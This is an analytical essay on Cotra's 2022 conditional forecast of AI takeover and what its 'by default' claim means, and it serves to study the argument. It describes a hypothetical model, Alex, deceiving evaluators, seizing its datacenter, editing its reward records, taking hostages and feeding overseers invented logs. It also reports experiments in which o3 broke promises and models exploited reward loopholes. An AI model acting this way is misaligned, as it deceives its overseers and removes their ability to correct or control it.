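# The No-Specific-Countermeasures Baseline in 2022 AI Takeover Forecasts: Objections and Defenses

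## What the 2022 takeover forecast assumed and concluded

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems seize control from humanity, by force or otherwise, so that humans cannot take it back. In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky credited the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the earliest detailed and influential accounts of how it might happen. He wrote that estimates of the risk ranged from about 1% to about 99%.

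In July 2022, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*. Cotra had found that conversations about the likelihood of an AI takeover soon turned to how people would respond to warning signs, or whether anyone would build systems powerful enough to defeat humanity in the first place. She set those questions aside by assuming that AI developers would take no preventive measures beyond basic and obvious ones, and concluded that a takeover would then be more likely than not.

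### Transformative AI and how developers might train it

Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different world, chiefly by automating research in science and technology, whatever its design. In 2022 Cotra thought that the world could plausibly develop such AI within 15 to 30 years, and that the chance of it arriving within ten years was above 5%. In the forecast's scenario, the AI produces decades' worth of innovation in months, and within a few years technologies such as atomically precise manufacturing and self-replicating space probes become feasible. Cotra often imagined this happening in the late 2020s, and Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that by November 2026 AI was already speeding up AI research sharply.

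The forecast concerns one way of building such a system with machine learning. Today's leading models are neural networks, mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers train a network by gradient descent. They give it an example of a task, and an algorithm shifts the values slightly so that the network would do better on that example. After enough repetitions, the network does well, on average, at the kinds of task it has practiced. In reinforcement learning, the network chooses actions and receives a numerical score, called the reward, for how well they turned out. Gradient descent then makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback bases the reward on people's judgments. By 2022, developers had used it to train models to follow instructions and to answer questions by searching the internet.

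Cotra calls doing this on a much larger scale "human feedback on diverse tasks", or HFDT. Developers train a single powerful network to master many hard tasks at once, such as software development, novel-writing, forecasting and games, using reinforcement learning on human feedback and other performance measures.

In training, the network first learns to predict what comes next in a text or video, which is how developers trained language models such as GPT-3. It then learns to imitate people by doing what a person would have done after a given sequence of observations. For a model that will work at a computer, the data might be recordings of employees' screens and keystrokes. By the end of this stage, the model does roughly the sorts of things people do at a computer, instead of pressing keys at random.

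Reinforcement learning comes last and proceeds in episodes, which are sequences of timesteps and can vary in length. In each timestep the model receives an observation, takes an action (which may be to do nothing), receives a new observation and sometimes receives a reward. Training pushes the model to maximize the discounted sum of its remaining rewards in the current episode, which Cotra calls simply "reward". If those rewards are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on up to rₙ, the sum is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γⁿrₙ, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

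The tasks and scoring can vary widely. A model might earn reward for solving Olympiad mathematics problems quickly and correctly, or for giving business advice that sounds promising to evaluators and works out well when people follow it. In some games, the developers might give the model a chance to cheat without its opponent noticing, and score a dishonest win far below an honest loss. Evaluators may also defer entirely to an automatic measure, such as the points in a game. Cotra compares this to working for a boss who relies heavily on sales figures but whose opinion is still what ultimately counts.

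Baseline HFDT is the simplest version of this approach. Developers choose tasks and rewards that produce behavior people judge to be desirable after inspecting the model's actions and their outcomes. By 2022, each technique involved had already been used in some state-of-the-art model. The new elements would be the scale of the model and the difficulty and variety of the tasks. In Cotra's view, a team with a suitable untrained network, enough computing power and the money to hire people to write and grade tasks could potentially have started right away, though the project would have been enormous.

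Some safer-looking methods fall outside the baseline because nobody had yet used them successfully to train a state-of-the-art model. One is feedback on a model's internal computation. Researchers might learn to interpret that computation, or they might add a training penalty on some feature of it, such as the time a model takes to think of an answer, on the theory that lying takes longer. Advanced forms of debate and iterated amplification are also excluded. These methods use AI systems to help people supervise AI systems, for example by having models point out flaws in each other's answers or by breaking a hard question into easier ones. Cotra reserves the word "advanced" for versions in which supervision keeps pace with the model so reliably that a model in training cannot find ways to deceive its supervisors. Simple versions belong to the baseline, but the border is fuzzy, since letting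 evaluators question a model is already a weak form of amplification.

### The three assumptions

The forecast applies only where three assumptions hold together:

- Racing forward: AI companies aggressively try to train the most powerful and world-changing models they can, and do not pause before those models could defeat all of humanity combined if they were so inclined.
- HFDT scales far: training larger models by HFDT on more and harder tasks eventually yields models that can advance frontier science and technology on their own, and that go on becoming more powerful after that. The size of the model and the nature of the tasks have to change along the way, but the overall training strategy does not.
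- Naive safety effort: AI companies work hard to make their models behave safely in day-to-day situations, but are not especially vigilant about a full-blown takeover, and take "only the most basic and obvious actions against that threat".

Cotra found the assumption about HFDT plausible enough to deserve a close look, though the post does not defend it. The assumptions about racing and about safety effort have another standing. Cotra adopted them as a starting point for discussing how to reduce the risk, without believing them true, and left it to Karnofsky to relax them in later posts. (Cotra did suspect that companies might end up racing after all, in which case the safety assumption could become accurate in effect, as the least cautious developers pulled ahead.)

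A developer who makes a naive safety effort aims for what Cotra calls behavioral safety, meaning acceptable behavior in every situation the model encounters, whether in normal training or in specific safety tests. Evaluators reward ethical and helpful conduct and penalize harm and deceit. If researchers find that the model gives deceptive answers to certain questions, they change the training data or the evaluators' instructions and train again. They then check whether the problem is gone by giving the model opportunities to misbehave that they kept out of the training data.

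Cotra expects this procedure to work well enough that eventually no safety test the developers can set up would show the model behaving deceitfully, illegally or harmfully. The procedure would also address prejudiced speech, encouragement of self-harm, and costly blunders such as deleting an entire codebase, all of which are obstacles to commercial use. A specific countermeasure is a measure that developers adopt to prevent takeover and that goes beyond rewarding good behavior and penalizing bad behavior.

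### Magma and Alex

Cotra makes the argument through a story about an imaginary AI company, Magma. It trains a model, Alex, to do everything a scientist can do from a desk with an ordinary computer, including looking things up, sending email, talking to collaborators, using design software, writing code, and training other models. For simplicity, Cotra assumes that Alex takes in an image of the screen and outputs a keystroke. While Alex is being trained in the lab, it stays on Magma's own servers without access to the live internet, and engineers can easily shut it down or go back to an earlier version. Magma later deploys it in the world.

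The story has five steps. In the first, Magma trains Alex with baseline HFDT until it is competent at a wide range of tasks and behaves safely as far as human evaluators can tell.

The second step is that Alex becomes generally competent. Models that played video games in the 2010s arguably memorized many specific sequences of moves. Memorization isn't enough for a model that has to do very well at a wide variety of tasks, so Alex develops an understanding of the world that it can apply to new problems. It also becomes good at making creative plans for open-ended, long-term goals. Magma designs tasks to develop both abilities because they are much of what makes a scientist useful. Training and general competence are the premises of the story, and Cotra thinks the remaining steps are likely to follow from them.

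Next, Alex acquires situational awareness, which is a model's understanding that it is a trained model and of how people train, test and use it. Cotra treats this as a matter of degree. Computer-controlled characters in video games have none. With the right prompt, GPT-3 could output that it was a language model from OpenAI, but it could not consistently predict text describing its own architecture and training. A laboratory mouse may understand that humans control its surroundings without knowing what an experiment is. Dogs know that stealing food is safer when nobody is looking, and schoolchildren make similar but cleverer inferences about their teachers. Alex ends up with more situational awareness than any of these. Cotra likens it to an English major who knows exactly how a professor's politics affect the grading of essays. A model that can do machine learning research and has spent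 its training interacting with human evaluators has plenty of evidence about its situation, so it needs no flash of insight to reach this level.

The fourth step is the one that has given the argument its best-known phrase. Alex comes to play the training game: it knowingly behaves in whatever way earns the most reward, including looking safe, even where that goes against its developers' intent. The reason is that people make systematic errors when they judge. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes around the Sun, it would probably earn more reward by hiding or softening the discovery than by reporting it. Magma's evaluators presumably have blind spots of their own, and where they do, a model that understands them can score higher by telling them what they want to hear. (The term remains in use: in 2026 researchers discussing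 *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* disagreed over whether current models do this.)

While Alex is in the lab, it does only modest damage. It shades its answers to suit an evaluator's politics, or puts most of its effort into the parts of a task that are easiest to measure. Students and politicians do this constantly, and nobody considers it an emergency. It matters more to the story that training has not made Alex straightforwardly honest and obedient. Training has produced some other strategy that looks like honesty and obedience in nearly every test, and nobody has seen what that strategy leads to when humans have less control.

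The last step begins when Magma deploys Alex. Hundreds of thousands or even millions of copies research computer chips, robots, AI software and other subjects that serve Magma's business, and Magma keeps training them on the results. Each copy processes information many times faster than a person does, and the copies' research lets Magma run more and better copies, which do still more research. Soon Magma's datacenter contains something like a civilization of its own, with better science and technology than the human one. Cotra compares the researchers looking in on it to someone from 1700 trying to follow a sped-up film of everything that happened between then and 2022. The researchers can no longer judge particular decisions, so they reward Alex according to crude signs, such as whether profits are going up and people seem better off.

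As the copies of Alex grow more capable relative to humanity, a takeover becomes more feasible. At some point, attempting one would be likely to earn more reward than continuing to please the evaluators with occasional manipulation. Alex could seize the datacenter and edit the record of its rewards. It could also take hostage the people who enter the rewards, or feed Magma invented logs and reports so that humans see only what it chooses to show them. In each case, it would also have to defend the arrangement against anyone who tried to undo it.

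Cotra finds it very plausible that Alex would come out of training with motives other than reward, but doesn't find this very comforting. Magma would then be trying to control something like an advanced alien species by punishing and rewarding its members to reshape their psychology. Whatever the aliens wanted, they could probably get more of it without Magma's control. If a first takeover attempt failed, a developer making only a naive safety effort would respond with a large negative reward. This would tend to make Alex more patient and its behavior harder to interpret, until it had an opportunity that humans could not stop.

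### The claim and Cotra's doubts about it

Cotra calls the conclusion a "narrow, but strong" claim. If developers race forward and scale up baseline HFDT to transformative AI and beyond, Cotra expects an AI takeover unless they adopt specific countermeasures. In Cotra's view, the effort that makes models behave safely while humans control them is not enough to prevent a takeover. The claim is narrow because it covers only that path of development. Cotra also says that avoiding takeover need not be extremely difficult, but that it probably requires measures beyond the basic ones.

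Near the end of the post, Cotra writes, "I'm not confident even this narrow claim is right." Cotra's mind would have changed most readily if somebody had found a flaw in the conceptual argument. Experiments seemed less likely to settle the question in 2022, because models then lacked the creativity and situational awareness to play the training game at all.

Cotra held the claim tentatively but had a practical reason to publish it. Baseline HFDT looked like the most straightforward way to train transformative AI soon, and several major companies were already trying to scale up something like it. Many researchers thought a takeover was unlikely and expected the usual practice of finding bad behavior and training it out to prevent it. If they were wrong, a company with a sincere, general commitment to safety could fix every problem it saw and deploy Alex, believing it had acted responsibly.

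### Karnofsky's companion pieces

The story of Alex assumes that enough AI systems could defeat humanity. Karnofsky, Cotra's manager, had argued for this separately in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). That essay covers only whether an attack by AI systems could succeed, not whether they would ever attack. Karnofsky uses "defeat" literally, to mean killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone.

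Karnofsky thinks AIs could be dangerous through numbers alone, even without the superintelligence that earlier writers had usually imagined, one far beyond any human in scheming and invention. He supposes that around 2036 a company creates an AI system that can do almost any intellectual work a human can do remotely. Training a system takes far more computing power than running it. On estimates from an earlier report by Cotra, the computing power used for training could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google, and something like 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and could research ways to run more copies on existing hardware, so their number might soon reach the billions. Humans could try to switch off the servers, but Karnofsky expects that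 so large a population would find a way around this, for instance by recruiting human allies to rent property and machines for it.

*Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* takes up the remaining question of motive. It largely presents Cotra's ideas for lay readers, and Karnofsky names Cotra's post as its most direct inspiration. It similarly assumes that AI companies race to build powerful systems by what Karnofsky calls black-box trial and error, push them to be ever more autonomous and ambitious, and take no specific countermeasures. Karnofsky also assumes that all this happens in a world otherwise much like today's, and calls this way of asking strategic questions nearcasting.

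"Aim" has a deliberately minimal meaning in the essay. The chess computer Deep Blue aimed for checkmate in the sense that it calculated which moves fit into a plan that led there, which required no desires. An AI assistant asked to buy a good television cheaply might aim for that in the same sense. Since it could send email and write code, its available moves would include lying to a seller or exploiting a security hole.

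To show how training could reward such moves, Karnofsky imagines grading an AI system's answers about gender relations in societies before agriculture, a subject on which Karnofsky had published a view. If that view is mistaken and Karnofsky defensively marks the system's correct answer wrong, the training penalizes honesty. Over many questions, a system that learns to answer honestly will then score worse than one that learns to work out what the judge believes and say that. If a panel audits the grades, the system has to convince the panel instead.

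From there the essay reaches much the same conclusion as Cotra's, that disaster is likely (more than 50% probable) without specific countermeasures. Karnofsky did not think the argument depended on many separate claims once a reader had accepted the starting assumptions, but he conceded that there was "an awful lot going on in those assumptions".

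## What the forecast claims and how "by default" is misread

Discussions of the forecast often say simply that AI takeover is the default outcome, which is close to something Cotra wrote. "Default" has at least three meanings in this debate, and evidence against the claim in one sense may be irrelevant to it in another.

### Three meanings of "default"

Suppose a doctor is treating a patient for a serious infection. The doctor might believe that the patient would probably die without antibiotics, that the patient will probably die on the present dose, or simply that the patient will probably die. A doctor who believes the first may well reject the other two, and the patient's recovery on antibiotics would not refute that first belief.

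Statements about AI takeover divide in the same way. In the no-prevention sense, the default is what happens if nobody specifically tries to prevent a takeover. In the continuation sense, it is what happens if people keep doing what they do now, including any preventive work already under way. In the prediction sense, it is the outcome a forecaster considers most likely after allowing for everything people might do, including things they would start doing only after a scare.

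If current safety work does nothing to prevent a takeover, the forecast is the same in the no-prevention and continuation senses of "by default". If it is also true that nobody is going to change course, the forecast is the same in the prediction sense too. A writer who believes both things can switch between these senses without contradiction, and perhaps without noticing, but this can mislead readers who don't share those beliefs about what the writer has shown.

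### What Cotra's wording supports

The post's title applies the claim that takeover is likely only to the easiest path to transformative AI, and only "without specific countermeasures". In the introduction, Cotra writes that takeover isn't certain but looks like "the best-guess default absent specific efforts to prevent it". The guess is about a world without those efforts, so it isn't a prediction of what will actually happen, though "best-guess" on its own suggests one.

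Cotra disowns the assumption about racing, the one about safety effort, or both at least four times in the post, first with the words "not because I believe they are true". Cotra doesn't think the assumption of naive safety effort is correct, but says of racing only that it isn't "necessarily correct", which fits the suspicion that companies might end up racing. The post uses "mainline" for what Cotra actually expects, and the story of Alex is not Cotra's mainline picture. So the figure of more than one half is not Cotra's overall probability of an AI takeover, which would also depend on the chance that the assumptions hold and the risk if they don't.

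The continuation sense is harder to set aside, since Cotra modeled the naive safety effort on what companies were doing in 2022. Magma's measures include:

- hiring more thoughtful evaluators
- telling the model explicitly not to cheat
- making it justify its choices
- training it on more varied situations
- adversarial training, in which developers construct situations that tempt the model to misbehave and penalize it if it does
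- going back to correct the reward when bad behavior turns out to have earned a good score

All of these were already in use or needed very little adaptation. But Cotra also knew researchers, some of them at AI companies, who were developing training methods specifically to reduce the risk of takeover, and the baseline leaves out their work. So even in 2022 the baseline covered less than people were doing, though it may have been close to what went into products.

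Developers in the no-prevention world still fix the problems they notice. In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, a later post in the same series, Karnofsky told a story that he called his "basic default picture" of what happens if people pay little attention to the risk. It begins with customer-service AIs that give false information, say offensive things and refuse valid questions. Companies train these habits out, and some observers conclude that the market takes care of safety. Years later, AIs fake data to make their new algorithms look better, or steal from bank accounts when asked to make money. Companies train that out as well, and the number of known incidents falls sharply. One character takes this as proof that the training works, but another replies that the AIs may only have become more patient and harder to catch.

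Karnofsky's best-known image for this kind of analysis is a little misleading. On Cold Takes, he suggested asking where a ship is pointed now before asking where it will end up. A ship's heading already reflects any steering by the crew, so the image fits the continuation sense of "by default". His assumption that developers take no specific countermeasures is stricter. He was clear, though, that he was discussing the risk under particular assumptions, not estimating its overall size.

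### How readers took the disclaimers

One reader of Cotra's post complained, as a "small quibble", that it said far too often that the safety assumption might be unrealistic. The reader thought a general audience might need the repetition, but that once or twice would be enough for the people likely to read this post.

Another reader, who thought the post was mostly great, advised Cotra to be less certain, at least in the introduction, that takeover was the default outcome. This reader expected it to be easier to train Alex to care about near-term results than about the distant future, especially if Magma preferred training it could finish quickly. Alex might then be more short-sighted than the people running the company, unlike the long-term planner in the story.

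Both readers could be right, because they were complaining about different parts of the claim. The disclaimers concern whether the assumptions are true. The second reader doubted that takeover follows from those assumptions, and Cotra admits doubt about this most frankly near the end of a very long post. She could reasonably have expressed more uncertainty at the start.

The repetition looks less excessive given how summaries can distort the argument. Longterm Wiki's *Cotra (2022)*, a reference page about the post, introduces takeover as "the default outcome of current training paradigms". A reader who stopped there would think Cotra was forecasting the result of present practice. A fuller summary on the same page restores part of the condition by describing what is likely without deliberate safety work, but it never mentions racing. It also lists adversarial training among the specific countermeasures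 that could prevent a takeover, whereas Cotra counted it among the basic measures that Magma would already be using and expected it to teach Alex to work out when it was probably being tested. The summary also calls takeover "the statistically likely outcome" without specific safety work, although Cotra's argument was conceptual and used no statistics on takeovers.

### Why Cotra set people's responses aside

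How people would respond to warning signs, the question that Cotra found taking over conversations, is important, but it can hide a disagreement about the technology. Cotra had talked to a few machine learning researchers who thought the Alex scenario much more likely than Cotra did, and yet thought the risk of training models that seek power much smaller. Two people like this might name the same overall probability of takeover while agreeing on almost none of the reasons for it. If both have to say what would happen in one fixed scenario, the disagreement comes out. (A fixed scenario also gives safety researchers something definite to prevent.)

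Including people's responses in the estimate from the start raises another difficulty, because those responses depend partly on whether arguments like Cotra's persuade people. Cotra thought that the world might coordinate to be more careful, but that this would take a lot of preparation and was much more likely if people agreed about the dangers of racing. A forecast that assumed a sensible response could reassure people who would otherwise have been worried enough to act, and so make that response less likely.

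Because of this choice, a reader who rejects an assumption may find little use for the rest. One machine learning researcher commented that baseline HFDT had approximately zero chance of producing a system able to automate all of science. The researcher thought the post was well reasoned if one accepted its starting assumptions, but was unsure what else to take from it. The estimate now looks too low, given how much AI was speeding up AI research by late 2026. The comment is still a good example of how to read a conditional forecast, because the researcher judged the reasoning separately from the truth of the assumptions.

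### Later uses of the word

In *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, Gillen and Barnett (2024) used "default" for a much stronger claim. They think catastrophe is the default "even with significant countermeasures", given the way AI development is going. This is the continuation sense of the word, with an allowance for extra effort. Cotra had said avoiding takeover need not be extremely difficult, but Gillen and Barnett doubt that anything short of a fundamental advance would be enough. They don't speculate about what that advance might be.

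Gillen and Barnett expect AI to do research on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer. People can specify such a task only by its outcome, because nobody knows the steps in advance. The AI will also meet obstacles it never saw in training. An AI that can do the task anyway must be good at finding actions that lead to a chosen result. But developers train AI by rewarding its behavior, and many goals could produce the same behavior in training. Gillen and Barnett conclude that the AI will probably pursue some goal its developers did not intend, and that it could escape realistic security measures to do so.

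They call these their "mainline beliefs", which is close to the prediction sense, unlike Cotra, who reserved "mainline" for something other than the scenario in the post. They still leave room for a conditional reading, since anyone who rejects an early step can treat each later section as a separate argument about what follows if its assumptions are true. They also thought that some sections likely contained mistakes, and that a mistake could plausibly change their conclusions dramatically. One reader suggested the punchier title "Catastrophic Misalignment is the Default", with the existing title as a subtitle, which would have moved the condition from the title to the subtitle.

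The condition changes again in *The Problem* (2025), in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, regards human extinction as the default unless governments step in to halt the development of superintelligence. MIRI defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity. Extinction is a worse outcome than the loss of control in Cotra's definition of takeover, and MIRI's research leadership put its probability at upward of 90% without an aggressive policy response in the near term. Cotra had set aside how people would respond, whereas MIRI treats a response by governments as the main thing that could change the outcome.

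In the comments on the piece, one reader wrote that doom was not clearly the default. Another comment put the chance of scheming, in which an AI secretly works against its developers, at perhaps 40% "by default" in systems that outdo the best human experts at most research done on a computer. The commenter used the phrase to mean that developers do no research aimed at preventing scheming, and only the work needed to make the systems commercially useful. This is very close to Cotra's no-prevention sense, applied to scheming instead of takeover, and the estimate is still below one half.

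A third critic objected that MIRI's argument skipped a period that might matter a lot. The critic thought takeover would be about a third as likely if AIs roughly as good as people at most skilled work existed for three years before vastly superior ones. The critic compared MIRI to someone who warns that an enemy will invade the East Coast when it could just as well be the West. A bigger army might be the right response to either invasion, but nobody could properly assess the warning from that description.

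A defender of the piece replied that nobody can say much with confidence about the period before superintelligence, and that a similar intuition leads MIRI to talk about default outcomes. Another commenter, a self-described outlier at MIRI, was deeply uncertain about the future and confident mainly that superintelligence would be a disaster if it arrived tomorrow. This commenter admitted that the phrase "default outcome" contains "important conditionals", and that MIRI seldom dwelt on them because it argued mostly with the public. MIRI does state its largest condition, the absence of government action, right beside the claim, but the public is the audience least able to work out the smaller ones for itself.

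### A test for "by default" claims

A reader can test any such claim by replacing "by default" with a clause that begins with "unless", using only what the author has written. For Cotra, takeover is likely unless developers stop before their models become dangerous enough to take over, the training method fails to scale, or developers adopt specific countermeasures. Gillen and Barnett expect catastrophe unless somebody makes a fundamental advance, and MIRI expects extinction unless governments halt development. If the author gives no such condition, the claim is either an unconditional prediction or a careless summary of somebody else's claim. Meeting a condition doesn't guarantee safety, since a takeover could still happen if developers adopted countermeasures that failed.

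The next question is whether the author expects the exception to occur. If the author doesn't say, as with Cotra's assumption about safety effort, the probability applies only if the exception doesn't occur, and anyone quoting it should include that condition. The view of Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, is easier to interpret. According to the published summary of his 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he thinks "our default trajectory" will have terrible consequences unless we get extremely lucky. Since nobody expects extreme luck, this is close to a prediction of what will happen on the present course, though he also thought urgent international coordination could change that course.

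## Whether the assumptions alone guarantee a takeover

Some critics suspect that the baseline's assumptions already contain its conclusion, in which case readers learn very little from the conditional forecast. A takeover may seem to follow directly from assuming an AI system that could defeat humanity, developers who don't stop, and safety work that takes only basic steps against takeover.

The assumptions don't specify what the system would try to do. Cotra describes a model that could kill or subdue everyone "if it were somehow inclined to". Most national armies could overthrow their governments, but most don't. The assumptions give Alex the means and remove most of the obstacles, but the argument still has to show why Alex would try to take over.

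### The argument in nine premises

Cotra divides the story of Alex into two premises and three consequences. A finer division makes it easier to see where a reader might disagree. Three premises come straight from the assumptions:

1. Baseline HFDT produces a generally competent, creative planner, and enough copies of it could defeat humanity.
2. Developers do not pause before that point, and they deploy the copies widely.
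3. Developers judge the model by its behavior, and they respond to bad behavior with penalties and more training.

The other six need arguments of their own:

4. The model understands how people train and evaluate it.
5. Playing the training game earns more reward than honesty does.
6. Training produces a model that plays the game.
7. If the model is after reward, it seizes control once that would earn more than pleasing its evaluators.
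8. If the model has other motives, it seizes control anyway, because human control gets in their way.
9. Penalties for failed attempts make the model more patient, and do not make it give up.

Premises 7 and 8 cover alternative cases, so only the one that applies has to hold. Premise 9 matters only if an early attempt fails. The argument therefore depends on four steps: the model understands its training, gaming it is rewarded, training produces a model that games it, and that model has a reason to seize control. If each step had a probability of 0.9 given the ones before it, the probability of all four would be 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. At 0.8 each, it would be about 0.41. These probabilities are only illustrative, and a takeover could also happen in some other way. But they show that a reader could accept every assumption, find every step probable, and still think this route to takeover less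 likely than not.

Later evidence supports the first of these steps. Cotra expected training to give Alex plenty of evidence about its situation, and thought that hiding this evidence would make the model far less valuable. In October 2026, Højmark and Newman reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions might affect later training. It did so unprompted, on tasks that mentioned neither training nor future models. In the examples they found, the model appeared to be protecting goals it believed its developers intended.

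### How much gaming pays

The argument for premise 5 is that human evaluators make mistakes. They reward falsehoods they already believe, and they underrate the long-term harm from quick fixes, the risk of rare disasters, and harms spread thinly over many victims. Cotra imagines Alex making Magma's supply chain more efficient day to day but more fragile in an unusual crisis. Evaluators would see the improvement and reward it. As long as training includes some opportunities like this, a model that exploits them will outscore one that is always honest.

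One reader of the post objected that the gap between the reward for truthfulness and the maximum reward depends on how people hand out rewards, and that a clever scheme might nearly close it.

Suppose an honest model earns a reward of 0.90 in every episode. A second model does the same in 99% of episodes, but in the remaining 1% it misleads its evaluators without being caught and earns 1.00. Its average reward is 0.99 × 0.90 + 0.01 × 1.00 = 0.901, compared with 0.900 for the honest model.

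Premise 5 holds in this example, but only narrowly. If looking for openings lowers the second model's reward by 0.002 per episode, its average falls to 0.899 and honesty earns more. Getting caught lowers its reward even more. If evaluators give a reward of 0 for any deception they catch, the model loses 0.90 each time they catch it and gains 0.10 each time they don't, so it would have to succeed more than nine times for every failure to earn more than it would by being honest.

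In an appendix, Cotra granted that if honesty earned almost as much reward as gaming, training might favor honesty because it is simpler or more natural, though she thought this far from certain. She expected honesty to earn significantly less. Her argument therefore depends on a substantial gap in reward, which the post supports with examples of human bias rather than measurements. The main text sometimes relies on a smaller gap, treating a few opportunities for gaming as enough to make it the best overall strategy. Even if gaming were the best strategy in such a case, training wouldn't necessarily find it.

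### Whether training would act on the difference

Real rewards also vary for reasons unrelated to honesty. If this variation has a standard deviation of 0.3, someone comparing the two models' overall average rewards would need about 720,000 episodes from each for a difference of 0.001 to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for distinguishing a real difference from noise.

Many current training methods allow a more sensitive comparison, because the model attempts the same task several times and the algorithm reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. On tasks where gaming works, the difference in score is 0.10, and about 72 attempts of each kind would reveal it to the same standard. Since only one episode in a hundred contains such a task, this would take 7,200 episodes of each kind instead of 720,000. A small average difference therefore does not guarantee that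 training would fail to reinforce gaming.

The model does have to try it first. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes how traits spread in training with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the formula makes the change in how common a trait is proportional to the trait's covariance with reproductive success, and in training, reward takes the place of reproductive success. If a share p of attempts show the trait, the covariance is

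p(1 − p) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it).

On tasks where gaming works, if the model games in 10% of its attempts, the covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.009. If it games in one attempt out of 10,000, the covariance is about 0.00001, and if it never games, the covariance is zero. The paper's toy experiment shows the same pattern. Reward depended only on a hidden quality of each action, but a trait that correlated with that quality also became more common. A trait with a negative correlation became rarer, and a trait that no action displayed couldn't become more or less common.

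This gives some support to an objection that another reader made in 2022. Gradient descent moves in small steps from wherever it starts, rather than searching all possible models for the one with the highest reward. If a model's abilities also grow gradually, its first attempts at deception will be clumsy, evaluators will penalize them, and the model may become reliably honest before it could ever deceive anyone well. Geodesic, a research group that studies the state of models before heavy reinforcement learning begins, has used another toy model to illustrate how behavior that is common at the start of such training can get most of the reinforcement and become more common still. But the starting point may not be honest, because a model that learns to imitate people is trained on many examples of flattery.

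Cotra's general reply is that counting on this is dangerous. Deep learning would have to be powerful enough to produce a transformative model, yet too weak to find a strategy that predictably earns more reward. Gradient descent may fall short of the best strategy in many strange ways, but there is no particular reason to expect those ways to suit us. Experiments suggest that models do find loopholes. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* put language models through four games with loopholes, one of which let them tamper with the reward, and the models often exploited them without being instructed to.

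### Turner's objection

Alex Turner, an AI researcher, raised a deeper objection in 2022. He argued that reward is a signal that strengthens whatever computation led to it, so a model can develop habits and aims that earned reward without caring about reward itself. Similarly, cocaine would strongly reinforce taking cocaine, but a person who foresees addiction can refuse to try it, so the reinforcement never happens. Some theorems do guarantee that reinforcement learning finds the strategy with the most reward, but they apply to procedures that pass information about reward back from every possible situation, which is impossible when training a large model.

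In the comments on her post, Cotra replied that she was agnostic about whether Alex would value reward for its own sake. Her claim was about how the model would behave. Models with many different psychologies could play the training game, and training selects for those that do. One critic of Turner added that, because rewards are imperfect, the model would discover the difference between doing a task and earning reward through ordinary tasks, without having to explore anything exotic.

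The reply supports less of the argument than it first appears to. A model might flatter evaluators out of habit, because agreement has been rewarded before, without ever thinking about how it earns reward. It would collect the extra 0.10 without knowingly playing the training game, and it might not recognize an opportunity to seize control as another way to earn reward. The argument that Alex's habits in the lab would lead to a coup requires Alex to have a general strategy of working out what earns the most reward.

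Varied training may produce a general habit of reasoning about what the evaluators will reward. Suppose that 1% of episodes contain openings for tricks, and that these openings come in 100 equally common kinds. A trick that fits only one kind is reinforced once in 10,000 episodes, while the general habit is reinforced once in 100. *Physics of RL* works out a toy model of this competition, in which reasoning about reward can start out very improbable and still dominate after training if the training is diverse enough.

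In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a more general treatment, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It introduces "trait selection decomposition", a mathematical framework that separates and measures the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The researchers tested it on several training setups and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Cotra had made the same argument informally in an appendix. Since HFDT trains on diverse tasks, the prediction favors premise 6, but it covers only the direction of the pressure, not how far a model like Alex would move.

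### Measuring reward-seeking in o3

A model that seeks approval from its grader, the automated process that scores its work, behaves just like one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about their graders.

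Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing a task no matter what, and OpenAI's leaders insisted on honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were swapped. The documents described only the preferences and never showed an AI acting on them, so the copies had no example to imitate. Both copies then worked on a coding problem in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task.

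Højmark and colleagues applied this to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run for capabilities, with no safety training. An early snapshot broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards task completion, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late snapshot, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the effect of the belief had grown from 16 percentage points to 78. They saw the same pattern in a test where the model had to falsify regulatory reports to succeed.

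They also tested style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks, at four points in the run. Across 14 coding evaluations, the grader's preferences gained influence on average relative to those of users, OpenAI's leaders and a fictional EU law, though the increase was clear on some evaluations and doubtful on others. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two of those other parties against each other, so the late snapshots had not simply become more responsive to everything they read. In a separate test on gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, training that rewarded cheating on coding problems raised the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

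This is the most direct evidence so far for premise 6. It also bears on Turner's objection, because the late snapshot's honesty depended on what it believed about the grader. If training had only given it habits that earned reward in the past, its honesty should have depended less on those beliefs. But the late snapshot already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents. Documents about a ruthless grader barely changed its behavior, while documents about an honest grader improved it substantially.

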